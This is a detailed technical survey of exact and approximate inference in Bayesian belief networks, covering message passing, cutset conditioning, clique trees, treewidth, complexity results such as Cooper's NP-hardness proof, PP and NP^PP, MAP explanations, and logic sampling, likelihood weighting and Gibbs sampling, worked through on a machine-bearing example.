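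Pearl (1986), in *Fusion, Propagation, and Structuring in Belief Networks*, gives an example with three murder suspects. The network is a chain from the killer to the last person who held the weapon, and from there to a fingerprint report. The killer was the last holder with probability 0.8, and each of the other two suspects with probability 0.1. The relative likelihoods of the report are 0.80, 0.60 and 0.50 if the last holder was suspect 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The program turns these into a message about the killer by averaging over the possible last holders, which for suspect 1 gives 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.75. Suspect 1 then produces an alibi, which enters as a separate message.

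| | Suspect 1 | Suspect 2 | Suspect 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of being the killer, from testimony | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| λ message from the fingerprints | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Probability after the fingerprints | 0.84 | 0.085 | 0.076 |
| λ message from the alibi | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability after the alibi | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

To get the bottom row, the program multiplies the testimony by both λ messages and rescales. It must not start from the 0.84, because that figure already includes the fingerprints. Pearl warns against a similar mistake, sending a variable's updated probability back to the neighbour that helped to produce it, which he calls "counting the same evidence twice". But the paper's figures for this step, 0.40, 0.33 and 0.26, come from multiplying by the fingerprint message twice. They make suspect 1 the most likely killer, when suspect 2 should be slightly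 ahead.

When a variable has several parents, the message it sends to one parent also depends on the information about the others. In Kim and Pearl's example, either a burglary or an earthquake can set off a burglar alarm. The alarm is ringing, and then the radio reports an earthquake. The report makes a burglary less likely because it explains the alarm. If there had been no evidence yet about whether the alarm was ringing, the report would not have changed the probability of a burglary, and the λ message to the burglary variable would have been the same for both of that variable's values.

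Each message crosses each arc once, so a single pass up and down the network updates every variable. For yes/no variables with at most $k$ parents, van der Gaag and Bodlaender, in *Comparing Loop Cutsets and Clique Trees in Probabilistic Inference*, put the running time at about $n \cdot k \cdot 2^k$ steps. The factor $2^k$ is the size of the largest table, which the expert had to fill in anyway. For a fixed $k$, the time grows in proportion to the number of variables. Pearl also valued the method because a person can interpret the intermediate numbers and trace a conclusion back through the messages that led to it.

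### What goes wrong in a loop

The engineer's bearing network is not singly connected, because two paths lead from wear (F) to shutdown (S), one through vibration (V) and one through heat (H).

Suppose the machine has shut down and the program passes messages as though there were no loop. F receives one message about the shutdown through vibration, which multiplies the odds of wear by about 3.1, and another through heat, which multiplies them by about 2.1. The program treats these as independent evidence and multiplies the odds by 6.6, when one shutdown should multiply them by only 4.5. It therefore calculates the probability of wear as 0.42 instead of the correct 0.336. Further rounds of messages do not correct the error. On this network the probability settles at about 0.375, and in other networks the messages may circulate indefinitely.

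The error also affects predictions. Before any evidence arrives, the probability of vibration is 0.17 and the probability of heat is 0.25. Message passing multiplies these to get 0.0425 for the probability of both, but the correct value is 0.074. The product includes terms such as (0.1 × 0.8) × (0.9 × 0.2), where the bearing is worn for the vibration but sound for the heat. In *Probabilistic inference in multiply connected belief networks using loop cutsets*, Suermondt and Cooper trace the wrong answers to such impossible combinations.

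### Cutset conditioning

Pearl's remedy was to reason by cases. If the program assumes that the bearing is worn, F no longer carries information between vibration and heat, and message passing works on what remains. The program runs once for a worn bearing and once for a sound one:

- With a worn bearing, vibration has probability 0.8 and heat 0.7, independently, and the probability of a shutdown is 0.7466.
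- With a sound bearing, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, and the probability of a shutdown is 0.1642.

Multiplying each result by the prior probability of its case gives 0.07466 and 0.14778, the same two sums as in the naive calculation, so the posterior probability of wear is 0.336.

The program finds the probability of any other variable by taking a weighted average of its probabilities in the two cases. Given the shutdown, vibration has probability 0.905 if the bearing is worn and 0.408 if it is sound. The weights have to be the probabilities of the two cases given the shutdown, 0.336 and 0.664, so the average is 0.575. *A Constraint-Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (Pearl, 2013), which is older than the 1986 paper despite its date, describes the weights as prior probabilities, which would give 0.458. The 1986 paper has the correct weights.

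The variables that the program fixes form a loop cutset. Fixing V or H would have worked as well as fixing F, but fixing S would not. Fixing a variable blocks a path through it unless both of the path's arrows point into the variable, in which case it opens the path. The shutdown was already observed in this example, but the loop remained. A cutset must therefore include, from every loop, a variable with at most one parent in that loop.

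Conditioning is exact, but it needs one run for every combination of the cutset's values. A cutset of ten yes/no variables needs 1,024 runs, and a cutset of thirty needs more than a billion. Some simple networks need large cutsets. Suppose an engineer models a chain of machines by joining copies of the bearing network end to end, so that the shutdown of one machine is the F of the next. Suermondt and Cooper call this shape a diamond ladder. No variable can cut two of its loops, so a ladder of 30 loops, with only 91 variables in total, needs 30 variables in its cutset and therefore more than a billion runs.

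Dynamic conditioning, a variant of conditioning introduced in *Conditioning Algorithms for Exact and Approximate Inference in Causal Networks* (2013), avoids this by fixing only the part of the cutset that each step needs. It takes time proportional to the length of the ladder.

### Clique trees

Pearl also considered merging V and H into a single variable with four values, which removes the loop. In the 1986 paper, he rejects this for loops of more than three or four variables because the tables become huge. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, made merging systematic by using overlapping groups of variables, which are often much smaller than the loops. Spiegelhalter, Dawid and colleagues (1993), in *Bayesian Analysis in Expert Systems*, note that one step, triangulation, came from research on relational databases. They also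 note that geneticists studying family trees had published very similar schemes by 1978, although nobody made the connection for another decade.

The method first turns the graph into a tree of groups:

1. Join the parents. The program draws a line between every two parents of the same variable and then drops the arrowheads. The result is the moral graph, so called because it marries the parents. In the bearing network the new line joins V and H. This step ensures that each variable ends up in a group with all its parents, so that the group can hold its probability table.
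2. Triangulate. The program adds lines until every cycle of four or more variables has a shortcut, a line between two of its variables that are not neighbours on the cycle. In the bearing network the line from V to H is already a shortcut across the only such cycle.
3. Form the cliques. A clique is a set of variables that are all joined to one another and that no further variable could enlarge. The bearing network has two, {F, V, H} and {V, H, S}.
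4. Connect the cliques in a tree, so that any variable found in two cliques is also in every clique on the path between them.

Triangulation takes more work if the shutdown S depends on two sensors, a vibration sensor A set off by V and a heat sensor B set off by H. Joining the parents of S adds a line from A to B, but F, V, A, B and H still form a cycle of five. Without lines across the cycle, the cliques would form a ring, and messages could circulate in it as before. Lines from V to H and from V to B divide the cycle into triangles, and the cliques become {F, V, H}, {V, H, B}, {V, A, B} and {A, B, S}.

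Each clique holds a table with one entry for every combination of its variables' values. The program first multiplies each of the expert's tables into one clique that contains all the variables in that table. In the bearing network, the tables for F, V and H go into the first clique and the table for S into the second.

The program then sends messages between neighbouring cliques. It computes each message, a table over the variables that the two cliques share, by summing over the sending clique's other variables. After a shutdown, the message from {V, H, S} contains four numbers, 0.95, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.01, one for each combination of vibration and heat. The program multiplies them into the table for {F, V, H} and sums over V and H, which gives 0.07466 for a worn bearing and 0.14778 for a sound one. Because the message covers V and H jointly, the program never treats them as independent.

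A full update takes two sweeps, one from the leaves of the tree to a chosen clique and one back out. Every clique then holds the correct joint probabilities of its variables, so the program can find the probability of any single variable by summing over one table.

On the diamond ladder, each loop gives two cliques of three variables, so a network of 91 yes/no variables has 60 cliques with 480 entries in all. For a ladder of $n$ variables, Suermondt and Cooper's *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* counts $110n - 119$ operations in its implementation. That is just under 10,000 operations for the 91-variable network, where conditioning would need a billion runs.

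### Treewidth and the cost formula

The amount of computation a clique tree requires depends mostly on the size of its largest clique. The width of a triangulation is the number of variables in its largest clique minus one, and the treewidth $w$ of the network is the smallest width of any triangulation of its moral graph. Subtracting one gives an ordinary tree a treewidth of 1. The bearing network has treewidth 2, and the treewidth of a singly connected network is the largest number of parents that any of its variables has.

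There are at most $n$ cliques, and with $d$ values per variable the largest has $d^{\,w+1}$ entries, so with the best triangulation

$$\text{cost} \approx n \cdot d^{\,w+1}$$

For yes/no variables and $w = 3$, the largest table has 16 entries. For $w = 30$ it has about 2.1 billion, which take up 17 gigabytes at eight bytes each. If running time follows the formula, a network that takes one second at $w = 3$ would take more than four years at $w = 30$. The number of variables matters much less, since doubling $n$ only doubles the running time, as does adding 1 to $w$.

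A small cutset also guarantees a small treewidth. Van der Gaag and Bodlaender prove this by taking a cutset of $c$ variables and deleting the arcs that leave them. The remaining network is singly connected, so its cliques have at most $k + 1$ variables. Adding the cutset to every clique gives a clique tree for the original network, with at most $k + 1 + c$ variables in any clique. If the number of parents is bounded, inference with a good clique tree is therefore never much slower than conditioning, and it can be much faster, as it is on the ladder.

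Conditioning can still be useful when memory is limited. Shachter, Andersen and Szolovits (2013), in *Global Conditioning for Probabilistic Inference in Belief Networks*, show that conditioning is a special case of the clique-tree method. Their generalised version lets a program save memory by running longer, or run the cases in parallel.

None of these methods is fast on every network, and Gregory Cooper's theorem implies that no exact method can be unless P = NP. Theorists later took up the separate question of whether some other method could be fast on networks with large treewidth.

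### Finding a good cutset or triangulation

The formula assumes the best triangulation, which is NP-hard to find. Suermondt and Cooper proved that finding the smallest cutset is also NP-hard. They used a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding the smallest set of points in a graph that touches every line, which was already known to be NP-hard. The reduction turns each point into a variable and gives the two variables at the ends of each line two common children, so each line becomes a loop of four variables. The children each have two parents in the loop, so they cannot cut it, and a cutset must include at least one of the line's two ends. The smallest cutset of the network is then the smallest vertex cover of the graph.

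In practice, programs use heuristics to find a small cutset. Suermondt and Cooper's heuristic repeatedly removes variables with fewer than two neighbours, which cannot be in a loop. From the remaining variables with at most one parent, it adds the one with the most neighbours to the cutset, removes it from the network and starts again. On 600 random networks of 20 or 30 variables, it found the best cutset about 70 percent of the time. When it didn't, its cutset required on average between 1.7 and 2.7 times the minimum number of runs, depending on the type of network. Van der Gaag and Bodlaender cite a later algorithm that guarantees a cutset with at most twice the minimum number of variables. This can still mean far more runs than the minimum, because a cutset of 10 yes/no variables requires about a thousand runs and a cutset of 20 requires about a million.

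Triangulation heuristics can also fail badly. Suermondt and Cooper describe a network in which many strands leave one ancestor and merge in pairs until they reach one common descendant. Fixing the ancestor's value cuts every loop, but maximum-cardinality search, the heuristic that Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter recommended, can produce cliques with one more variable than there are strands. Suermondt and Cooper took this as a case where conditioning is usually better, and proposed a hybrid that fixes a few variables and builds a clique tree for the rest. Van der Gaag and Bodlaender point out that the heuristic missed a clique tree for this network with at most four variables per clique. The hybrid was still reasonable, since users have to work with the triangulation their program finds.

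The builder of an expert network can spend a long time searching for a good triangulation, because the graph stays the same from one patient or machine to the next and the triangulation can be reused for every later question.

### Relevance reasoning

A single question often involves only part of the network. Suppose the engineer has felt strong vibration, has not checked for heat or a shutdown, and wants the probability of wear. Nothing observed lies below H or S, and the engineer is not asking about either, so the program can delete both. The answer is 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47, and the loop is gone. Lin and Druzdzel (2013), in *Computational Advantages of Relevance Reasoning in Bayesian Belief Networks*, combine this step with several others that simplify a network before inference starts:

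- Delete barren variables, such as H and S here. A variable is barren if the user has neither observed it nor asked about it, and the same goes for all its descendants.
- Delete variables that the evidence makes independent of the one in question. If the engineer has seen that the bearing is worn and wants the probability of heat, vibration is irrelevant unless the shutdown has also been observed. The program can check this from the graph alone, using a test called d-separation.
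- Average out nuisance variables, which affect the answer but lie on no path that carries information from the evidence to the question. If the age of the machine influenced wear, the program could average over age once and store the resulting 0.1 for F.
- Absorb the evidence. Once a variable has a known value, the program removes its outgoing arcs and keeps only the matching part of each child's table.

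All but the averaging are cheap, and averaging is cheap too when the nuisance variables form a singly connected piece.

Lin and Druzdzel tested the approach on CPCS, a network of 422 variables covering part of internal medicine. The whole network would not fit on their workstation, so they used 360 of the variables and generated 50 cases with ten random findings each. Using a single clique tree for all 360 variables took an average of 464 seconds per case. The program could instead take the variables that still needed updating one at a time and build a small clique tree for the part of the network relevant to each. This took 24 to 32 seconds, depending on whether the program also removed nuisance variables, and still produced a probability for every variable.

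Some of that gain may come from the program's triangulation routine, which Lin and Druzdzel found did little to keep cliques small. Relevance reasoning also has to triangulate again and build new clique trees for each set of evidence. On several networks from a tutoring system, it was often slower than using a single clique tree when the user wanted every probability. But when the user asked about only a few variables, it was consistently orders of magnitude faster.

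## The proof that exact inference is NP-hard, 1987, and its refinements

In 1987 Gregory Cooper, then at Stanford, proved that exact inference is NP-hard, a year before Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter published the clique tree. He published the proof first as a technical report and then in a journal, as *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks* (1990).

### From a formula to a network

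The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause joins three variables, or their negations, with "or". A small example is

$$(a \lor b \lor c) \land (\lnot a \lor \lnot b \lor c)$$

The first clause is false only when all three variables are false. The second is false only when $a$ and $b$ are true and $c$ is false. The other six of the eight assignments satisfy the formula.

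Cooper turns a formula into a belief network in three steps:

1. Each logical variable becomes a node without parents that is true with probability 1/2, like a fair coin.
2. Each clause becomes a node whose parents are the clause's three variables. Its table contains only zeros and ones, because the node is certain to be true if its parents' values satisfy the clause and certain to be false if they don't.
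3. A chain of AND nodes joins the clauses. The first AND node has the first two clauses as parents, and each later one has the previous AND node and the next clause. The last node in the chain is Y.

The example gives six nodes: three coins, two clauses and Y. Once the coins have landed, the tables fix everything else, so each of the eight ways they can land contributes either 1/8 or nothing to the probability that Y is true. Six of them contribute, so the probability is 0.75. For a formula with $n$ variables,

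$$\Pr(Y=\text{true}) = \frac{\text{number of satisfying assignments}}{2^n}$$

The probability of Y is 0 if the formula is unsatisfiable and at least $1/2^n$ otherwise, so a program that computes it decides whether the formula is satisfiable. If the program were fast on every network, it would solve 3-SAT quickly, and therefore every problem in NP. The reduction works even without evidence, because it uses only a prior probability.

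The translation also has to be fast, so Cooper joins the clauses with a chain of AND nodes. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses gives 100 coins, 400 clause tables of eight rows and 399 AND tables of four rows, for a total of 4,896 numbers. A single AND node with all 400 clauses as parents would need a table with $2^{400}$ rows. An online textbook exercise, aimacode's *Investigate the complexity of exact inference*, hints at one variable "for the conjunction of clauses", but writing out that variable's full table would make the proof invalid.

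Deciding whether a probability is above zero is both NP-hard and in NP, which makes it NP-complete. It is in NP because a single combination of values with a non-zero probability proves that the answer is yes, and anyone can check that combination by multiplying table entries. Course notes from the University of Illinois call Bayes net inference NP-complete, which is accurate for this yes/no question. Computing the probability itself appears to be harder.

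### Inference counts solutions

To decide satisfiability, the reduction uses only the fact that the program's answer, 0.75, is not zero. The answer also gives the exact number of solutions, because 0.75 of the eight possible assignments is six.

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the problems of counting solutions that a computer can check quickly. The standard example is counting the assignments that satisfy a formula. Counting can be hard even when finding a solution is easy. If every clause has only two variables, a fast algorithm can decide whether the formula is satisfiable, but Leslie Valiant proved in 1979 that counting its solutions is as hard as any problem in #P. So if Cooper's network is built from such a formula, a program can quickly determine whether the probability of Y is zero, but nobody knows a fast way to compute that probability.

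Dan Roth showed that exact inference is #P-complete. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1993), he studied how hard it is to count the solutions of restricted kinds of formula, and the 1996 journal version is the usual reference for the #P-completeness result. Strictly speaking, inference can't belong to #P, because a probability is a fraction, not a count. Kwisthout and de Campos resolve this in their *Lecture notes* by splitting unequal chances into equal ones.

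We can apply their idea to the engineer's bearing network. Every entry in its four tables is a whole number of hundredths, so we can picture $100^4$, or 100 million, equally likely paths through the network. The machine shuts down on 22,244,000 of them, and the bearing is worn on 7,466,000 of those. Exact inference amounts to making these two counts and dividing the second by the first, which here gives the familiar 0.336.

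Theorists have good reason to think that #P is much harder than NP. As Huggins notes, a fast algorithm for a #P-complete problem would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that starts with NP. The next level includes questions such as whether some setting of one group of variables makes a formula true for every setting of another group. If P = NP, the whole hierarchy would be easy, but as far as anyone knows, counting could still be hard, and exact inference could therefore still be intractable.

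### Thresholds and the class PP

People who use a belief network often don't need an exact probability. A new bearing costs the engineer $1,000 and running on a worn one costs $5,000, so the engineer should replace the bearing if the probability of wear is above 0.2. But in the worst case, deciding whether the probability is above a threshold is no easier than computing it.

Threshold questions belong to PP, which John Gill and Janos Simon introduced in the 1970s. A problem is in PP if there is a fast program that flips coins and outputs "yes" with probability above one half exactly when "yes" is correct. Kwisthout and de Campos prove that threshold inference is in PP by describing such a program. For the engineer's question, the program simulates the machine once, drawing each variable's value after its parents' values. If the simulated machine did not shut down, the program outputs "yes"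 with probability 0.5. If it shut down with a worn bearing, the probability is 0.9, and if it shut down with a sound one, 0.4. Overall, the program outputs "yes" with probability

$$0.778 \times 0.5 + 0.0747 \times 0.9 + 0.148 \times 0.4 \approx 0.515$$

The result is above one half because the probability of wear, 0.336, is above 0.2. If it were 0.2, the overall probability would be exactly one half, because 0.9 is four times as far above one half as 0.4 is below it.

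Taking a majority vote over many runs of the program is impractical when the margin is tiny. Detecting a margin of size $\delta$ takes roughly $1/\delta^2$ runs, which is a few thousand for the engineer. If a formula has 50 variables, and one more than half of its assignments satisfy it, the margin is about $2^{-50}$. The vote would then need about $2^{100}$ runs, far more than the $2^{50}$ needed to try every assignment.

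*Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2011) gives a short proof that PP contains NP. The proof adds a new variable $z$ to a formula with $n$ variables, and the question becomes whether more than half of all assignments satisfy "the formula or $z$". Every assignment with $z$ true satisfies it, and these are half of the total, so there is a majority exactly when the original formula has a solution. For the two-clause formula, all 8 assignments with $z$ true and 6 of the 8 with $z$ false satisfy it, which makes 14 out of 16.

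Littman, Majercik and Pitassi's *Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2001) connected belief networks with formulas in which some variables take random values. Later papers cite it for the theorem that threshold inference is PP-complete, meaning that it is in PP and at least as hard as every other problem in PP. A program that could answer threshold questions would be nearly as powerful as one that computed exact probabilities. For example, in a network of Cooper's kind with 100 coins, the probability of Y is one of $2^{100}+1$ multiples of $1/2^{100}$, and repeatedly halving the range finds it in 101 questions.

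The difficulty depends on the threshold in a way that researchers misunderstood for years. Several papers on Bayesian inference assumed that it is PP-complete to decide whether at least half of all assignments satisfy a formula with three variables per clause. Akmal and Williams (2021), in *MAJORITY-3SAT (and Related Problems) in Polynomial Time*, proved that it takes only linear time. One such clause rules out an eighth of all assignments, so six clauses with no variables in common leave at most $(7/8)^6$, or 45 percent, and the answer is no. If the formula doesn't contain six such clauses, at most 15 variables are enough to touch every clause, and the algorithm can try all their values. It then has a simpler formula to deal with, although a variable that occurs in very many clauses needs separate treatment. ("Linear" does not mean practical here, because the constant factor in the version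 they present is above $10^{118}$ in the worst case.)

For Cooper's network, built from a formula with $n$ variables and at most three per clause, this gives an odd pattern:

| Question about the probability that Y is true | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is it above 0? | NP-complete |
| Is it at least 1/2? | linear time |
| Is it above $2^{-2n/3}$? | PP-complete |
| What is it exactly? | #P-hard |

Cooper's theorem still holds, since it depends only on the top row. Littman and colleagues' result also holds, because belief networks can represent formulas with longer clauses. Akmal and Williams show that adding a single clause of unlimited length to formulas with up to four variables per clause makes the majority question PP-complete again. A network can represent the long clause as a chain of OR nodes. More generally, it can have one node for every logical operator in a formula, as in the proof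 Kwisthout and de Campos use.

### The most probable explanation

Someone diagnosing a fault may want the single most likely combination of causes instead of a probability for each. This problem has two versions: most probable explanation (MPE), which assigns a value to every unobserved variable, and maximum a posteriori (MAP), which assigns values only to a chosen set and sums over the rest. Kwisthout warns that the literature has used these names inconsistently. Solomon Shimony's *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) is about MPE, despite its title.

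The two versions can give different answers. Suppose the engineer has felt strong vibration and knows nothing else about the machine. The most probable combination of the other three variables is a worn bearing, heat and a shutdown, with probability 0.0532 / 0.17, or 0.31. But the probability of a worn bearing is only 0.47, so MAP for the bearing alone gives "sound". The probability of a sound bearing is spread over several combinations, the most probable of which has probability 0.25.

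Choosing the most likely value of each variable separately doesn't reliably find the most probable explanation either. After a shutdown with no other observations, the bearing is probably sound (0.66), the machine probably vibrates (0.575), and it probably runs hot (0.71), but the probability of all three together is under 0.08. The most probable explanation, a sound bearing with heat and no vibration, has a probability of 0.36.

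MPE is hard because there are so many combinations to choose from. The probability of any one combination is easy to compute, since it is a product with one table entry per variable. The yes/no problem of whether some combination has a probability above a given number is therefore in NP. Shimony proved that MPE is NP-hard and remains so under various restrictions on the shape of the graph. Cooper's network gives a quick way to see that MPE is NP-hard, because if the evidence is that Y is true, any explanation with a non-zero probability has to contain a satisfying assignment. In singly connected networks, however, Pearl's variant of message passing finds the best explanation in linear time.

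MAP is harder because evaluating even one candidate requires a sum over the remaining variables, which is itself an inference problem. Park and Darwiche (2011) proved in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations* (first published in 2004) that MAP is complete for the class NP^PP. This class contains the problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time by a computer that can answer any PP question in a single step. A standard example is deciding whether the first $k$ variables of a formula can be set so that most settings of the others satisfy the formula.

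Their proof builds a network with one node per operator and takes as evidence that the formula is true. If, under a given setting of the first $k$ variables, a fraction $f$ of the settings of the remaining variables satisfy the formula, then the joint probability of the given setting and the evidence is $f/2^k$. This probability is above $1/2^{k+1}$ exactly when $f$ is above one half, so solving MAP answers the question. In the two-clause example, suppose $c$ is the only variable to choose, which makes the threshold 1/4. If $c$ is true, all four settings of $a$ and $b$ satisfy the formula, and the joint probability is 1/2. If $c$ is false, two of the four do, and the joint probability equals the threshold but does not exceed it.

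MAP is also harder for ordinary clique-tree software, which can combine variables in any order when it computes a sum but in MAP must finish summing before it starts to maximise. Park and Darwiche tested this on 100 random networks of 100 variables. The widths they found ranged from 11 to 18 for ordinary inference and from 22 to 34 with 25 MAP variables. Each unit of width doubles the computation, so the easiest case required about 2,000 times as much computation and the hardest about 65,000 times as much.

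Park and Darwiche also proved that MAP is NP-complete on singly connected networks, which have no loops and on which both ordinary inference and MPE are easy. Their network represents choosing one clause of a formula at random and checking whether any of the formula's variables satisfies it, one variable at a time. The node $S_0$ holds the number of the clause, with each of the $m$ clauses equally likely. Each logical variable is a node $X_i$ that is true or false with equal probability. The node $S_i$ has parents $S_{i-1}$ and $X_i$. Its value is 0 if any of the variables up to $X_i$ satisfies the clause, and the clause number otherwise. The $S$ nodes form a single chain and each $X_i$ is connected only to $S_i$, so the graph has no loops.

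The probability that the last node in the chain is 0, given an assignment, is the share of clauses that the assignment satisfies. Given the evidence that this node is 0, the most probable setting of the coins is therefore one that satisfies the most clauses. In the two-clause example, each of the six solutions has a joint probability of 1/8 with the evidence, and each of the other two assignments has 1/16. A program that found the most probable setting would also determine whether all the clauses can be true together.

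The chain nodes in this proof need many values, but Kwisthout's *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* (2015) cites a later proof by Cassio de Campos that MAP remains NP-hard on singly connected networks of yes/no variables. Park and Darwiche also proved that approximating MAP even very roughly is NP-hard on such networks.

Some MAP problems are still manageable. With ten yes/no MAP variables, a program can try all 1,024 settings if ordinary inference is fast. According to Kwisthout, MAP is also tractable when the treewidth is small, each variable has few values, and the best explanation has a high probability. If that probability is above one half, each value in the explanation must also have a probability above one half, so ordinary inference on one variable at a time finds the explanation. For harder cases, Park and Darwiche suggest starting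 from a guess and changing one MAP variable at a time. When ordinary inference is feasible, each step takes about as much computation as one inference.

### Would an expert draw such a network?

A natural objection to Cooper's theorem is that no expert would write down a network of coins and logic gates. The proof relies on conditional probability tables of zeros and ones, and a graph with as many loops as the formula requires. Each variable that appears in two clauses creates a loop, because the paths through those clauses rejoin further down the chain.

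The zeros and ones turn out not to matter for exact inference. Replace each clause node with a test that comes out positive with probability 0.6 if the clause is true and 0.4 if it is false, and remove the AND chain. Let $N_k$ be the number of assignments that satisfy exactly $k$ of the $m$ clauses. The probability that all the tests are positive is

$$\frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{k=0}^{m} N_k \, (0.6)^k \, (0.4)^{m-k}$$

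For the two-clause formula, this is (6 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.24) / 8 = 0.33. One such number doesn't determine how many assignments satisfy both clauses. But giving each clause two independent tests, then three, and so on, produces further equations in the same unknowns, and $m+1$ equations determine every $N_k$, including $N_m$, the number of solutions. A fast exact algorithm for networks with such mild probabilities could therefore also be used to count solutions. The argument requires answers accurate to many decimal places, so it doesn't show that rough answers are hard to compute. Extreme probabilities do matter for rough answers.

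Inference can be hard even when the graph does not look like a logic circuit. In their slides *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout and de Campos describe a two-layer network in which every lower node is the OR of two fair coins. If the coins are diseases and the lower nodes are findings, this is the shape of QMR-DT, the Stanford network for internal medicine, with two possible causes per finding instead of about ten. A disease probability of one half is unrealistic, however. The probability that all the findings are present is the number of solutions of a formula with two variables per clause, divided by $2^n$, where $n$ is the number of diseases. Kwisthout and de Campos use this network to argue that even the majority question is PP-complete, a claim Akmal and Williams have since refuted. Valiant's theorem still implies that the exact probability is #P-hard to compute.

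The difficulty of inference here depends on the evidence as much as the graph. If an OR node is false, all of its causes must be absent, so the probability that a set of findings is absent is a simple product. *The Complexity of Bayesian Networks Specified by Propositional and Relational Languages* (Cozman and Mauá, 2016) proves that inference in networks of coins and OR nodes is fast if every variable in the query and the evidence is set to false, and PP-complete if true and false values may be mixed. The same holds for AND nodes with true and false exchanged. Diagnosis on the same network can therefore take much more computation for a patient with many findings present than for one with few.

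The objection fails even more clearly for MAP. Park and Darwiche proved that MAP remains NP^PP-complete even when the network has only two layers of binary variables, there is no evidence, and every probability is arbitrarily close to one half.

The objection is more convincing when applied to loops, because every hard family of networks contains loops (later work on treewidth makes this precise) and an expert might draw only a few. But QMR-DT had already shown that an expert's network can be hard even if nobody designed it to be.

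An expert system also answers many questions about one network, so it can do some of the work in advance. Cozman and Mauá cite a method by Adnan Darwiche and Gregory Provan that compiles a network once into a structure from which a program can answer each later question in time proportional to the structure's size. Inference in any fixed network then counts as polynomial, because the structure's size is treated as a constant. But that size may be exponential in the size of the network, so the result doesn't guarantee fast answers.

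Cooper concluded that researchers should stop looking for an exact algorithm that is fast on every network and instead work on special cases, average cases and approximations. Pearl's message passing was already an algorithm for one special case. Average-case analysis was less promising, because it has to assume how often each kind of network occurs, and it is hard to say what a typical expert's network looks like. Chavez and Cooper published their randomised approximation algorithm in 1990, the same year as the journal version of the proof. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximate inference is NP-hard as well.

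## Sampling, and the proof that approximation is also hard, 1986 to 1997

Cooper had recommended approximation, which suits belief networks because a program can use their tables to generate thousands of imaginary cases and count how often an event occurs. The simplest way to do this is logic sampling, which Max Henrion proposed in 1986.

### Logic sampling

The program goes through the variables, parents before children, and draws each value at random from the table row that matches the parents' values. For the engineer's machine, it first sets the bearing to worn with probability 0.1. If the bearing is sound, the program draws vibration with probability 0.1 and heat with probability 0.2. If only heat occurs, the machine shuts down with probability 0.5. Each run produces one imaginary machine, and the share of these machines that shut down over many runs is an estimate of the probability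 of a shutdown.

Hauskrecht, in *Monte Carlo approximation methods*, uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error. With $M$ samples, the chance that the estimate is off by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, it is enough to draw

$$M = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. An error of at most 0.01 with 95 percent confidence takes about 18,400. The number of variables does not appear in the formula, so a network of a thousand variables needs no more samples than the bearing network, although each sample takes longer to draw. This doesn't contradict Cooper's theorem, because an error of 0.01 is far too coarse to tell a probability of zero from one of $1/2^n$.

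Sampling becomes impractical when the evidence is very improbable. To estimate the probability of wear after a shutdown, the program has to discard every imaginary machine that kept running. It keeps 22 percent of its samples, which is tolerable. But if the evidence has a probability of one in a hundred million, the program needs about 1.8 trillion attempts to get 18,400 usable samples. Such evidence is common, because any particular combination of many findings is improbable, even when no single finding is.

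*A Randomized Approximation Analysis of Logic Sampling* (Chavez and Cooper, 1990) shows how a program can predict this waste. For each finding, the program looks up the smallest and largest probabilities in the finding's table. The product of the smallest probabilities is a lower bound on the probability of the evidence, and the product of the largest is an upper bound. If the upper bound is tiny, the program can reject logic sampling as impractical before drawing any samples.

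### Likelihood weighting

Likelihood weighting avoids discarding samples. Shachter and Peot (2013), in *Simulation Approaches to General Probabilistic Inference on Belief Networks*, a paper from 1989, describe it as a small change to logic sampling, and Robert Fung and K. C. Chang proposed it in the same year. The program sets the observed variables to their observed values and draws only the others. It then gives each sample a weight, the probability of the evidence given the values it has drawn for the evidence's parents:

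$$\text{weight} = \prod_{i \text{ observed}} \Pr(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i)$$

After a shutdown, a sampled machine with heat but no vibration gets a weight of 0.5, and one with neither gets 0.01. The estimated probability of a worn bearing is the total weight of the samples that have one divided by the total weight of all samples.

The method still works badly when a few rare samples carry most of the weight. On the bearing network, 65 percent of the samples have neither vibration nor heat, and they contribute only 3 percent of the weight. In a more extreme case, a fault has probability 0.001, and an alarm sounds with probability 0.99 if the fault is present and 0.0001 if it is not. Once the alarm sounds, the probability of the fault is 0.91. But a program that draws 500 samples has a 61 percent chance of never drawing the fault, in which case it will report a probability of zero. The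 user cannot detect this error from the output, because all 500 weights are the same.

### Straight simulation

Judea Pearl's 1987 method, straight simulation (which statisticians call Gibbs sampling), also fixes the observed variables, but it changes one sample repeatedly instead of drawing new ones. The program gives the unobserved variables arbitrary values, then redraws each in turn from its distribution given the current values of all the others, recording the values as it goes. Each redraw takes little computation because the distribution depends only on the variable's Markov blanket, which consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Suppose the machine has shut down and the current sample has a worn bearing and heat. The program redraws vibration by comparing 0.8 × 0.95 for "yes" with 0.2 × 0.5 for "no", which gives "yes" a probability of 0.88.

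Every sample now agrees with the evidence, and over a long enough run the recorded frequencies approach the correct probabilities, provided that no table entry is zero. Pearl thought that dozens of runs would give reasonable accuracy. In their 1987 paper *Stochastic Simulation of Bayesian Belief Networks*, Chin and Cooper (2013) found that the number needed depends on how strongly the variables depend on one another. Their simplest example has two yes/no variables. The first is true with probability 0.5, and the second agrees with it with probability 0.999. If both are true, each keeps the other true for about 500 passes on average. A user who stops after 100 passes will probably get an estimate of 1 when the correct probability is 0.5. If the second variable always agrees with the first, the simulation never leaves its starting state.

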